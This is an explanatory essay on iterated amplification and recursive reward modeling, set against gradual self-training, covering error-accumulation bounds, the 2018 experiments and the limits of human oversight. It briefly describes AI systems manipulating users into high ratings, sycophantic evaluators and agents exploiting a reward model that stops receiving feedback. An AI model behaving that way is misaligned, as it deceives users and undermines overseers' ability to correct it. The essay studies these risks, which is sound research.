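# Human judgment as the anchor of iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling

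## Why a chain of models that train each other needs human judgment

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are methods from 2018 for training AI systems on tasks that a person cannot judge alone. In each round of training, the current system helps produce the training signal for the next one, and the rounds repeat as the systems improve. The hope is to extend human oversight to work such as securing a large computer network or making economic policy. But a system late in the chain learns mostly from the output of earlier systems. If that output is wrong, evidence of the error has to come from outside the chain, and for most of these tasks the only available source is human judgment.

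Gradual domain adaptation is a simpler chain of the same general kind. People label some data once, and a classifier then retrains itself repeatedly as the data drifts. Researchers have worked out in some mathematical detail when this succeeds and when it fails, so it is a useful comparison for the two newer methods.

### Where a training signal comes from

In supervised training, a program adjusts itself until its outputs match the right answers, called labels, attached to a set of examples. To build a junk-mail filter, someone labels a few thousand messages as junk or not junk, and the program fits a rule to those labels.

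Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. For example, senders of junk mail change their wording, and last year's filter starts to miss some of it. People could label new mail to retrain the filter, but that takes time. Self-training is faster. The old filter labels this month's messages, and a new filter trains on these "pseudo-labels" as if a person had assigned them. Some of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and the procedure doesn't identify which.

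Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers often use learning from human feedback. Suppose the mail program also drafts replies. A person reads pairs of drafts and picks the better one in each pair. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks, and then train the drafting model to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model scores all the drafts that the person doesn't judge.

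Distillation means training one model to produce directly what a slower or larger system produces. If a clerk and five assistants need an hour to write an excellent reply, a model can train on their replies and learn to write similar ones much faster.

These techniques share the need for a training signal, which is information about how well a learning system is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can supply it for the board game Go, since the rules determine who won, and a person can supply it for labeling images. Neither can supply it for designing a transit system, because a person cannot take in enough of the problem to judge a proposal, and waiting to see how it turns out takes years. Developers are then tempted to train on a measurable substitute. Christiano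 and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which may be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society until a system optimizes it hard, because the system can then score well by manipulating users into giving high ratings.

The Go case also shows that a chain of models does not always need people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, improves by training on play that its earlier versions helped to generate, without any human opinion about which moves are good. This works because the rules score every game. Iterated amplification has a very similar structure, but Christiano and colleagues name its lack of an external objective as the key difference. Since no rules score its results, information about which results are good has to come from somewhere else.

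### Three chains

Gradual self-training repeatedly retrains a model on its own labels, called pseudo-labels, for data that drifts in small steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested it on a classifier that sorted photographs of high-school seniors from 1905 to 1973 by gender. They gave the classifier labels for only the first 2,000 pictures, which ran up to 1935. It was right on 98% of other pictures from those years, but on only 75% of pictures from 1969 to 1973. Pseudo-labeling those late pictures directly and retraining on them raised the figure only to 77%. Moving forward through the 14,000 unlabeled pictures in between, one slightly later batch at a time, raised it to 84%. Small steps help because the classifier still labels most of the next batch correctly, though in bad cases the error can multiply at every step.

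In iterated amplification, a person, H, trains a model, X, to answer questions. H splits a question that is too big to answer alone into subquestions, copies of X answer those, and H combines the answers. X then learns to give the combined answer directly, a step called distillation, and the improved X helps H with harder questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses network security as an example. A person who cannot assess the defense of a whole network can still divide the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact, and can also judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. At the start X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an enormous team of copies of H would produce. The 2018 experiments used a hand-written program in place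 of H, so they tested the training loop but not whether people can do H's part.

Recursive reward modeling starts from ordinary learning from human feedback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a first agent, $A_1$, on feedback from an unaided person, then having each agent $A_{k-1}$ help the person evaluate the next agent, $A_k$. One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading whole novels is slow, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and the person uses their notes to grade the novel. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel. The method relies on this being true more generally, and Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They regard their method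 as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation.

The three schemes differ in who supplies the training signal once the chain is running. The table counts training on the source labels as round 1 of gradual self-training.

| Scheme | Who supplies the signal in round 1 | Who supplies it in round *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | People, who label the source domain | The classifier from round *k* − 1, through its pseudo-labels |
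| Iterated amplification | H, with no useful help from X yet | H, who splits the question and combines the answers that copies of X give |
| Recursive reward modeling | A person judging the work of $A_1$ unaided | A person judging the work of $A_k$ with help from $A_{k-1}$ |

A person appears in every cell but one, but this may be a smaller advantage for the two newer methods than it looks, because the person's share of the work shrinks. Leike and colleagues expect the user to do less of the evaluation as *k* increases, and to leave more of the detail to automated systems as trust in them grows. A user who approves a novel after reading only a plot summary has taken part in the round, but it is unclear how much that approval adds.

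### What counts as an anchor

An anchor is the point at which information about the right answer enters a training chain from outside the models in it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for autonomous AI systems in general, and includes the entry of human-authorized standards as well as facts. The labels on the early portraits are an anchor, and H's way of combining subanswers appears to be one too. Christiano and colleagues stress that their method has no outside measure of a good answer. The standard exists only in how H combines the subanswers, which usually takes value judgments as well as factual knowledge.

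A starting point differs from an anchor. It is used only once, and it may hold no information about the right answer, as with an X that begins by answering at random. In gradual self-training, the source labels are both the starting point and the anchor. Nobody outside the chain contributes anything after them, so the classifier's label for a portrait from 1970 rests on labels for portraits from 1935 or earlier. In the other two schemes, human judgment can anchor every round, provided that the person contributes something in each one.

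A monitor watches a system and may raise an alarm, but if it reads only the system's own records, it has nothing independent to compare them with. Li and colleagues give the example of a bibliography, where an entry with authors, title, journal and year can look the same whether or not the article exists. Checkers who read only the citing paper cannot tell whether it does, however many there are. Finding out takes a search of the literature. An audit that Li and colleagues cite found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist.

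Having a human in the loop therefore does not guarantee an anchor, because a person at the end of a chain may bring in no outside information. An automatic literature search does bring some in, even with no person present. Suppose the assistant's summary of the fantasy novel omits that the plot falls apart in the last third, and the person reads only the summary. The reward model then trains on a verdict about the summary as though it were about the novel.

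When a program can check every output against a specification, as it can with formal proofs, Li and colleagues place the human anchor at the design stage. People have to make sure the specification matches what they want, and after that the checks can run with almost no human attention. Amplification is meant for tasks that lack such a specification, such as work on transit systems or economic policy.

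### Two questions about the chain

Leike and colleagues compare the case for their method to a proof by induction. Roughly, people can trust $A_1$ because they could judge its work directly. If a trustworthy $A_{k-1}$ makes the evaluation of $A_k$ good enough, then $A_k$ is trustworthy too, and so on up the chain. They say the argument depends on a limit to how far errors accumulate, and they call whether errors do accumulate an important open question. Each step passes on a property that holds only approximately, unlike the exact property in a mathematical induction, and the step can fail in two ways.

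Human verdicts may stop being informative as tasks get larger. A verdict is informative if it changes the odds that the work is right, measured on the task that matters. Suppose half of all submissions are right, and a reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Approval then raises the odds that a submission is right from even to three to one. If the submissions get longer and the same reviewer comes to approve 90% of both, approval leaves the odds unchanged, even if the reviewer reads carefully. A model trained on those verdicts learns to produce work that the reviewer will approve, whether or not it is right.

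Errors may also build up even while the verdicts remain informative, because some verdicts are still wrong and the next model trains on them too. BlueDot, an organization that runs courses on AI, gives the example of an evaluator prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It helps train a worse agent, which becomes the evaluator in the next round. The natural defense is to check the current system between rounds against human-verified ground truth, which consists of answers that people established without relying on that system. The owner of the junk-mail filter might telephone the senders of two hundred messages and compare what they say with the filter's sorting. Finding mistakes this way is useful, but whether errors keep building up depends on how much of the existing error the re-check removes.

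In 2018 both questions were fairly academic, because the experiments on iterated amplification covered five toy problems with known solutions. Models now take on work that takes a person a lot of time even to review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives around 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom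 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. According to that summary, METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the update, which includes far longer tasks, finds some capabilities still growing exponentially. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

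A reviewer who checked a sixteen-hour task by redoing it would spend two full working days and lose most of the benefit of having a model do it, so reviewers will probably use other models to help them, as in recursive reward modeling. They also have a lot of work to check. Li and colleagues cite Google's report that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve.

The horizons come from tasks that favor the models. METR explains that the tasks behind the GPT-5 figure are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can score. The models are weaker on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. A 50% horizon also means that about half of the attempts at tasks of that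 length fail. A program can pick out the failures on METR's tasks, but a person would have to find them in a transit plan, probably with a model's help.

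## What source labels settle in gradual domain adaptation

People label only the source data in gradual self-training, so it is the simplest chain for studying how long human answers stay useful. It is also a baseline for the newer methods, where human judgment would have to take the place of the source labels. In the first theoretical analysis of gradual self-training, Kumar and colleagues found that errors can multiply at every step under fairly weak assumptions, but that under stronger ones an imperfect classifier can become the best possible one and stay that way.

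### The problem and the algorithm

The data come from a sequence of distributions, or domains, $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_T$. Each example has features $x$, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and a true label $y$, either 1 or −1. People have labeled $n_0$ examples from the source domain, $P_0$. Each later domain provides $n$ unlabeled examples. Neighboring domains are similar, but $P_0$ and the target domain, $P_T$, may have no examples in common. The goal is a classifier that makes few errors on $P_T$.

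The classifier computes a score for each example and predicts 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Gradual self-training then runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier $\theta_0$ on the labeled examples from $P_0$.
2. Use $\theta_0$ to label the examples from $P_1$. Record each pseudo-label as a plain 1 or −1, however close the score was to zero.
3. Train a new classifier $\theta_1$ on those examples, treating the pseudo-labels as true.
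4. Do the same with $\theta_1$ and $P_2$, and continue until $\theta_T$.

A small example from Kumar and colleagues shows why the intermediate domains matter. All the positive examples start at (1, 1) and all the negative ones at (−1, −1), and the source classifier uses only the second coordinate. Over two steps, the second coordinate of the positives falls from 1 to 1/3 and then to −1/3, while that of the negatives moves the opposite way. The source classifier therefore classifies every point correctly in $P_0$ and $P_1$, but incorrectly in $P_2$. Self-training directly on $P_2$ fails because every pseudo-label is wrong. Retraining on $P_1$ first works because the pseudo-labels there are still correct. To separate the classes in $P_1$ by a wide margin, the new classifier has to rely mainly on the first coordinate, which never changes, so it also classifies $P_2$ correctly.

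### How much one step can raise the loss

The main theorem covers linear classifiers, whose score is $w \cdot x + b$ for a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The length of $w$ is at most a fixed number $R$. This limit is a form of regularization, a restriction that stops a model from fitting its training labels in extreme ways. Here it keeps the boundary away from the data, because an example can score 1 or more only if it lies at least $1/R$ from the boundary.

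Kumar and colleagues measure performance with the ramp loss. The loss on an example is 1 if the classifier is wrong, 0 if it is right with a score of at least 1 in absolute value, and in between if it is right with a smaller score. The average loss is therefore never lower than the error rate. They chose the ramp loss because it never exceeds 1 on any single example. The more common hinge loss has no such limit, and they construct a case where a classifier starts with an arbitrarily small hinge loss and gets everything wrong after two steps.

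The size of a shift, $\rho$, is the farthest any example has to move to turn one domain's positives into the next domain's positives, or its negatives into the next domain's negatives (the Wasserstein-infinity distance). The theorem assumes that $\rho$ is less than $1/R$, so that an example a full margin from the boundary cannot cross it in one step. It also assumes that the share of positives stays constant.

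Let $\theta$ be the current classifier, $P$ the current domain, $Q$ the next one and $\theta'$ the classifier after retraining on $Q$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$L(\theta', Q) \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\, L(\theta, P) + \alpha^* + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

$L(\theta, P)$ is the average ramp loss of $\theta$ on $P$, measured against the true labels. $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss any permitted classifier could achieve on $Q$, and is zero if a wide enough gap separates the classes. The last term accounts for sampling error. It depends on $B$, a limit on the typical size of the inputs, and shrinks as the number of unlabeled examples grows.

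The multiplier in front of $L(\theta, P)$ is the product of two factors, $1/(1 - \rho R)$ and 2. The old classifier can mislabel an example from $Q$ only if the matching example in $P$ was on the wrong side of the boundary or within $\rho$ of it. Any such example in $P$ had a loss of at least $1 - \rho R$, so their share cannot exceed $L(\theta, P)/(1 - \rho R)$. The factor of 2 appears because wrong pseudo-labels both distort the training data and make the new classifier look better than it is, since training measures its loss against them.

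Applying the theorem $T$ times gives a bound for the whole chain. Write $\beta$ for $2/(1-\rho R)$ and $\alpha_0$ for a limit on the source classifier's loss that is no smaller than $\alpha^*$ in any domain. Then

$$L(\theta_T, P_T) \le \beta^{T+1}(\alpha_0 + s).$$

Here $s$ is the theorem's sampling term with $\delta/T$ in place of $\delta$, so that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the bound holds for all $T$ steps at once. The exponent is $T+1$ instead of $T$ because the bound must also account for the $\alpha^*$ that every step adds.

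Suppose the source loss is 0.01 and $\rho R$ is 0.2, so that examples move by a fifth of the margin in each step. Then $\beta$ is 2.5. Leaving out the sampling term, the bound is $2.5^4 \times 0.01$, or about 0.39, after three steps, and about 0.98 after four. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless from the fifth step on. To keep the bound below 0.5 for ten steps, the source loss would have to be about 0.00002.

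Leaving out the sampling term understates the bound. Even if $BR$ is only 1, about its minimum when a full margin separates two equally large classes, each domain would need around half a million unlabeled examples to reduce the term to 0.01 in the three-step case with $\delta$ at 0.05.

The bound is still better than having no intermediate domains, since the classifier in the example above went from no errors to misclassifying everything in two steps. If the classes are perfectly separable, the source classifier makes no errors and has a full margin, and unlabeled data are unlimited, gradual self-training keeps the error at zero for any number of steps. The error grows when the source classifier starts with some error, which the later steps can multiply.

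### When errors multiply and when they vanish

This upper bound is too pessimistic when the data do not shift. It still grows exponentially in that case, because $\beta$ is at least 2, but Kumar and colleagues prove separately that the loss after $T$ rounds is at most $(T+1)\alpha_0$, which grows linearly. They also show that when the data do shift, the loss can grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

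Their example puts all the data on a number line, with the classifier's boundary at 0. Half of the examples are negative and lie at −10. Most of the positives lie around 1, but a few, making up a share $\alpha_0$ of all the data, lie just to the left of 0, so the classifier labels them negative. Every two steps, another group of positives moves closer to the boundary and then across it. The classifier labels the positives that have crossed as negative and trains on those labels, so its boundary doesn't move. The first group makes up a share $\alpha_0/2$ of the data, and each later group is twice as large as the one before.

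If the error starts at 1%, it grows to 1.5% after two steps, 4.5% after six and 32.5% after twelve. After fourteen steps the classifier mislabels every positive example, or half of the data. A boundary at −5 would have classified every point correctly at every step. True labels for a few points just left of 0 would have exposed the mistake early.

The example shows that error can grow exponentially under Kumar and colleagues' assumptions, but nothing suggests that real data usually behave this way. The error roughly doubles every two steps, whereas the bound at least doubles with each step, so both grow exponentially but the bound grows faster. The growth in error comes from the doubling that Kumar and colleagues built into the data. The classifier's mistakes stop it from following the later groups as they move, but don't cause them to move.

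Stronger assumptions lead to a much better result. Suppose that unlabeled data are unlimited and that each class is a round cloud of points (a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction), with the positives centered at $\mu_t$ and the negatives at $-\mu_t$. The center $\mu_t$ stays at least a fixed distance from the origin and moves by at most a quarter of that distance in each step. The best classifier for domain $t$ has weights pointing along $\mu_t$. If the source classifier's weights start within 1/4 of the best ones (scaled to length 1), and each round of retraining searches only near the previous weights, then the final classifier is exactly the best one for $P_T$, however many steps there are. It still makes some errors because the clouds overlap. The proof assumes that each round finds the best weights in the region it searches, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether self-training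 actually does.

This result holds because the retraining objective depends only on how far examples lie from the boundary, and it favors a boundary through the sparsely populated region between the clouds. Unlabeled data are therefore enough to find the boundary, but they don't show which side is positive, because reversing all the weights flips every prediction and leaves the objective unchanged. The source labels determine which side is positive, and small steps preserve that choice. The centers have to stay away from the origin because, if the two clouds could merge and separate again, unlabeled data would look the same whether or not the clouds had swapped places.

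### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound for gradual self-training that grows far more slowly:

$$\varepsilon_T(h_T) \le \varepsilon_0(h_0) + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_t(h)$ is the average loss of classifier $h$ in domain $t$, $h_0$ is the source classifier, $h_T$ is the final classifier, and $\Delta$ is the average distance between neighboring domains. $O$ hides constant factors, and $\tilde{O}$ also hides logarithmic factors. The source loss now appears once, with no multiplier. If the shift and the sampling error together add 0.02 per step, a source loss of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.09 after four steps, compared with 0.98 under the earlier bound.

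This doesn't contradict the number-line example, because the two papers measure distance differently. Kumar and colleagues define $\rho$ as the farthest that any example moves, no matter how many move. $\Delta$ can be an average over all the examples, so it is larger when more of them move. In the number-line example, each group that crosses is twice as large as the last, so the average distance also doubles at each step, and $T\Delta$ grows exponentially along with the error. The additive bound also holds in that example if $\Delta$ is the farthest distance instead of the average, but it passes 1 within a few steps and then no longer limits the error.

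In their proof, Wang and colleagues first show that if a classifier's score changes only gradually as its input moves, its losses on two domains differ by at most a constant times the distance between the domains. They then argue that retraining on pseudo-labels changes the loss only by a sampling error, assuming that the new classifier reproduces the pseudo-labels exactly on its training examples.

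The first part of the argument holds for any fixed classifier, including a source classifier that never adapts. Its loss on the target is at most its source loss plus a constant times the path length, with no sampling error from retraining. The additive bound is therefore good evidence that gradual self-training does limited harm when the total shift is small, but it doesn't show that adapting is better than doing nothing. The older bound is much looser, but it does show that adapting has an advantage, because under the same assumptions a classifier that doesn't adapt can get everything wrong.

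The term $T\Delta$ is the length of the path from source to target, the sum of the small shifts. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this length is never less than the direct distance between source and target, and equals it only when the intermediate domains lie along the shortest path. Detours make the term larger, so someone who can choose or generate the intermediate domains should place them along that path. The paper offers a method for doing this.

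Wang and colleagues also derive a best number of steps. If $L$ is the distance from source to target and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest average step allowed, the best number is

$$T^* = \max\left\{\frac{L}{\Delta_{\max}},\ \tilde{O}\!\left(\left(\frac{1}{1+\Delta_{\max}\sqrt{n}}\right)^{2/3}\right)\right\}.$$

The first quantity is the smallest number of steps that can cover the distance. The second is below 1, apart from constants and logarithms, so the formula usually gives the fewest steps that the permitted step size allows. Each extra step adds sampling error from another round of pseudo-labels, and He and colleagues attribute this accumulation to the lack of true labels. In experiments on four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the target error first fell and then rose as they added steps, and the theory explains the rise better than the fall.

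### Results on portraits and rotated digits

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on the school portraits and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the digits they labeled images rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and set images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees as the target, with the angles in between as intermediate domains. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the classifier could not follow a particular digit as it turned. On source images the classifiers were right 97% to 98% of the time. The target was much harder:

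| Method | Accuracy on late portraits | Accuracy on rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Source classifier without adaptation | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training directly on the target | 77% | 33% |
| Self-training on all unlabeled images pooled together | 79% | 38% |
| Gradual self-training | 84% | 88% |

The pooled version used the same intermediate images as the gradual one but did far worse on the digits, so the order of the images matters as well as the extra data.

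A variant of the experiment kept the same source and target, but its intermediate domains mixed in a growing share of digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, 5% more at each step, instead of rotating the digits gradually. Neighboring domains then had nearly the same composition, but any image that changed jumped by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5%, practically the same as direct self-training. For gradual self-training to help, the individual examples must change by small amounts between domains.

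The experiments also support the theory on regularization. Without a limit on the weights, retraining can scale them all up, which brings the loss on the classifier's own pseudo-labels close to zero without changing any prediction. In the direct comparison, where both versions started from the same unregularized source model, removing regularization lowered accuracy from 83% to 77% on the portraits and from 84% to 46% on the digits. Kumar and colleagues summarize the drops as starting from 84% and 88%, but those figures come from the main experiment. Training on the classifier's probabilities instead of plain labels gave 80% on the portraits and 44% on the digits, for much the same reason, since the old classifier already matches its own probabilities perfectly.

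Regularization remained important as data increased, unlike in ordinary supervised learning. With 2,000 images rotated in twenty steps of 3 degrees, the regularized version reached 93% accuracy and the unregularized one 56%. With 20,000 images, the figures were 87% and 55%. These runs also show how far the multiplicative bound can be from practice. The bound does not apply directly to neural networks, but over twenty steps even the smallest possible $\beta$ would multiply the source loss by about two million.

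Newer methods have mostly superseded these results. In *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) smoothly shift the emphasis from each domain to the next during training. They report 97.6% accuracy on rotated digits and 87.1% on the portraits, though they rotate the digits by only 45 degrees, and a more detailed breakdown in the same paper peaks at 86.1% for the portraits. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report 97.0% on digits and 87.6% on portraits, compared with 83.8% and 82.6% for the original method. Six years of work have thus raised accuracy on the real photographs by about five points, and roughly one in eight of the later portraits still gets the wrong label.

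The newest method also makes more use of the source labels. At every step, Huang and colleagues move the model's internal representations of the source images toward the current domain, and penalize the model if the original classifier no longer gives those images their true labels. Removing this penalty lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on the portraits and 2.0 on the digits. The labels are still the original ones, so they add no new information about what the later images show, but the penalty gives some protection against forgetting how the early images were labeled.

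High scores also depend on having real intermediate data. Wang, Cao and colleagues' method scored 82% to 84% on the rotated digits with only source and target data, and about 96% with one real intermediate domain added. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder problem of generating the intermediate domains artificially. Its method, which works from compressed versions of the images, scored 86.4% on the portraits but only 51.0% on digits rotated by 60 degrees. In the same test, the dynamic-weighting method scored 43.9% and the original gradual self-training scored 39.9%.

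### When labels given once stay useful

The first classifier has to be accurate, because its mistakes become training data for the second. How accurate it must be depends on the data. When the data form round, well-separated clusters, a rough first classifier is enough, and later rounds correct its errors. Under the weaker assumptions, a source error of 1% may already be too high for a chain of five steps.

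Each domain also has to be nearly separable, with few examples close to the boundary between the classes, because a small shift carries those examples across it. If even the best classifier has some loss, the multiplicative bound adds that loss again at every step. The shifts must be small compared with the gap between the classes, and small for each example, as the experiment with mixed-in digits showed. Whoever collects the data has some control over the size of the shifts, for instance by gathering unlabeled examples more often.

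Class proportions matter for a simpler reason. Suppose a junk-mail filter misclassifies 1% of ordinary mail and 20% of junk. If junk makes up 5% of the mail, the overall error is about 2%. If junk grows to half of the mail, the error rises to 10.5%, even though no message has become harder to classify. A new filter trained on the first filter's pseudo-labels then learns from about five times as many mistakes.

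Finally, the classes have to keep their meaning. When generating intermediate domains, He and colleagues explicitly assume that there is some description of the data in which the same features go with the same labels in every domain. Huang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both list reliance on this assumption as a limitation of their methods. This condition is the hardest to check. Suppose that people in one office gradually come to want the newsletters they used to mark as junk, while people in another office, with exactly the same mail, don't. Gradual self-training gets no new labels, so it produces the same filter for both offices, and that filter misclassifies every newsletter in one of them. More unlabeled mail or smaller steps would not help, and without new labels along the way, nobody running the chain could tell which office they were in.

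## Where human judgment enters amplification and recursive reward modeling

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling could give the two offices different filters, because a person takes part in every round and can object when the filter discards a newsletter that people now want. In both methods, the person's decisions, including these objections, train a second model to imitate the person, and the filter learns from that model rather than directly from the person.

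### The amplification procedure

Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for a person, H, working with several copies of a model, X. To answer a question, $Q$, H asks a subquestion, $Q_1$, and gets an answer, $A_1$, from a copy of X. H can read each answer before choosing the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, $m$, H writes a final answer, $A$. The transcript is the list $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_m, A_m, A)$.

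X needs far more training examples than a person could produce this way. Christiano and colleagues therefore train another model, H′, to predict what H would do at each point in a transcript. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers questions with X's help, and the system stores the transcripts.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts, learning to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
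4. X trains on the questions and final answers from process 3, learning to answer directly without subquestions.

Only process 1 involves a person, so X learns H's judgment indirectly, through H′. H′ has an easier task than X because it only has to split questions and combine subanswers, so it should need much less data.

H has to keep doing this work throughout training, because H′ has to predict how H responds to subanswers, and those change as X improves. Early in training most subanswers are useless, so an H′ trained only on those transcripts would have seen few, if any, examples of H using a good one. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep updating H′ with new transcripts. But these record what H does with X's current answers, so they reveal a mistake in those answers only if H notices it.

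Mistakes may be hard to notice because H doesn't have to see the whole problem. If asked about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, H can look at small parts of it and leave the rest to copies of X.

### One question over two rounds

In one of the 2018 tasks, X has to learn to compute the result of applying a permutation, $\sigma$, up to 63 times. The permutation rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64. Suppose it sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2 and 2 to 7. Then $\sigma^4(1)$, the result of starting at 1 and applying $\sigma$ four times, is 7.

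H can look up any single step, such as $\sigma(1) = 3$. Christiano and colleagues call these lookups primitive questions. The answers come from the problem itself instead of from X, and they are always correct. For longer questions, H uses the rule

$$\sigma^{2n}(x) = \sigma^n(\sigma^n(x)),$$

which replaces one long chain of steps with two chains half as long. An odd number of steps takes one more lookup.

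In the first round, X answers at random. When asked for $\sigma^2(1)$, H looks up $\sigma(1) = 3$ and $\sigma(3) = 5$ and answers 5 without using X. After enough examples like this, X can answer two-step questions directly.

In the second round the question is $\sigma^4(1)$. H asks X for $\sigma^2(1)$ and gets 5, then asks for $\sigma^2(5)$ and gets 7. H answers 7, and X trains to give that answer directly. H can then use X's four-step answers to answer eight-step questions, and each further round doubles the number of steps again. Real training has no sharp boundaries between rounds, and the number of steps X can handle grows gradually.

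If X had wrongly given 2 for $\sigma^2(1)$, H would have asked for $\sigma^2(2)$ next and passed on the result. H would have made every decision correctly, but the final answer would have been wrong, and X would have trained on it. Such errors compound as questions get longer. If X gets 95% of two-step questions right, makes independent mistakes and imitates its training answers perfectly, it gets about 90% of four-step questions right, 81% of eight-step ones and only 44% of thirty-two-step ones. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this, with the combination of H′ and X at each level of difficulty slightly less accurate than X alone was at the level below.

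X learned the task despite the errors because two-step questions stay in the training mix. Their answers come from lookups, so X keeps getting correct examples. As X improves on short questions, the training answers for longer ones improve too. Gradual self-training in its original form can't correct errors this way, because it never goes back to the source labels.

### How H defines the task

Christiano and colleagues write that the objective is only "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies of X", so training cannot reveal a wrong rule. If H's rule had applied $\sigma^n$ once instead of twice, X would have learned that function just as readily, and its training loss would have fallen as usual.

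Anyone can check independently whether H's rule for permutations is right, but that isn't possible for the choice between two transit system designs, which Christiano and colleagues also work through. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Copies of X could split the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and split those further. The subanswers might show that one design costs a fifth less and the other serves the outskirts better. Two people could accept all of this and still choose different designs, and an X trained with either of them would learn that person's priorities. H's judgment is an anchor in the full sense here because no lookup could supply those priorities.

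For the method to work, H must be able to coordinate several copies of X so that they do better than one copy alone. The collaboration can be very inefficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from.

Christiano and colleagues also expect H's role to shrink. They write that X could eventually help to weigh the considerations, and that a very sophisticated X might choose the subquestions as well. H defines the task through these two decisions. If X takes them over, it will apply what it has learned of H's priorities, including anything that H′ got wrong.

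### What the 2018 experiments tested

The experiments covered five tasks. A hand-written program replaced H, and the last column of the table shows how many times the experimenters called it.

| Task | What X has to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where a number ends up after many applications of $\sigma$ | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to each other | 6,000 |
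| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 links | 24,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model directly on true answers, which took tens of millions of labeled examples, about a thousand times the number of calls to H. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, but think learning to split a problem will usually remain much easier than learning to solve it.

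This is good evidence that the loop can be stable even though X's training target changes as X improves. Stability took some care to achieve. When generating training answers, H′ consulted an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one, which seemed to make early runs more stable. The problems also started small and grew only when X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from H′ and X, so passing this test showed that X agreed with the rest of the chain. That was a reasonable substitute for accuracy here because H's rules were correct.

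The program never misread a question or got tired, and its lookups never failed, so the experiments did not test human judgment. In the network-security example, the closest equivalent of a lookup is a person deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious, and people sometimes get that wrong.

The program for shortest paths shows one way that H could catch X's mistakes. When X proposes the first stop on a route, the program looks up whether a link connects the starting point to that stop. If there is no link, it returns a question mark instead of an answer. The lookup checks X's proposal against a fact from outside X, so it catches an impossible first stop, but it doesn't catch a possible one that leads to a detour.

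### Recursive reward modeling

In recursive reward modeling, the user judges results instead of showing how to reach them. Leike and colleagues suggest that in step $k$ the previous agent, $A_{k-1}$, could help the user judge $A_k$ by summarizing large amounts of data, providing background information, interpreting what is happening inside $A_k$ or solving smaller problems that the user hands over.

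Like H′ in amplification, the reward model stands in for the person on most examples. It also needs a steady supply of new human feedback, because an agent can learn to exploit a reward model that has stopped receiving it.

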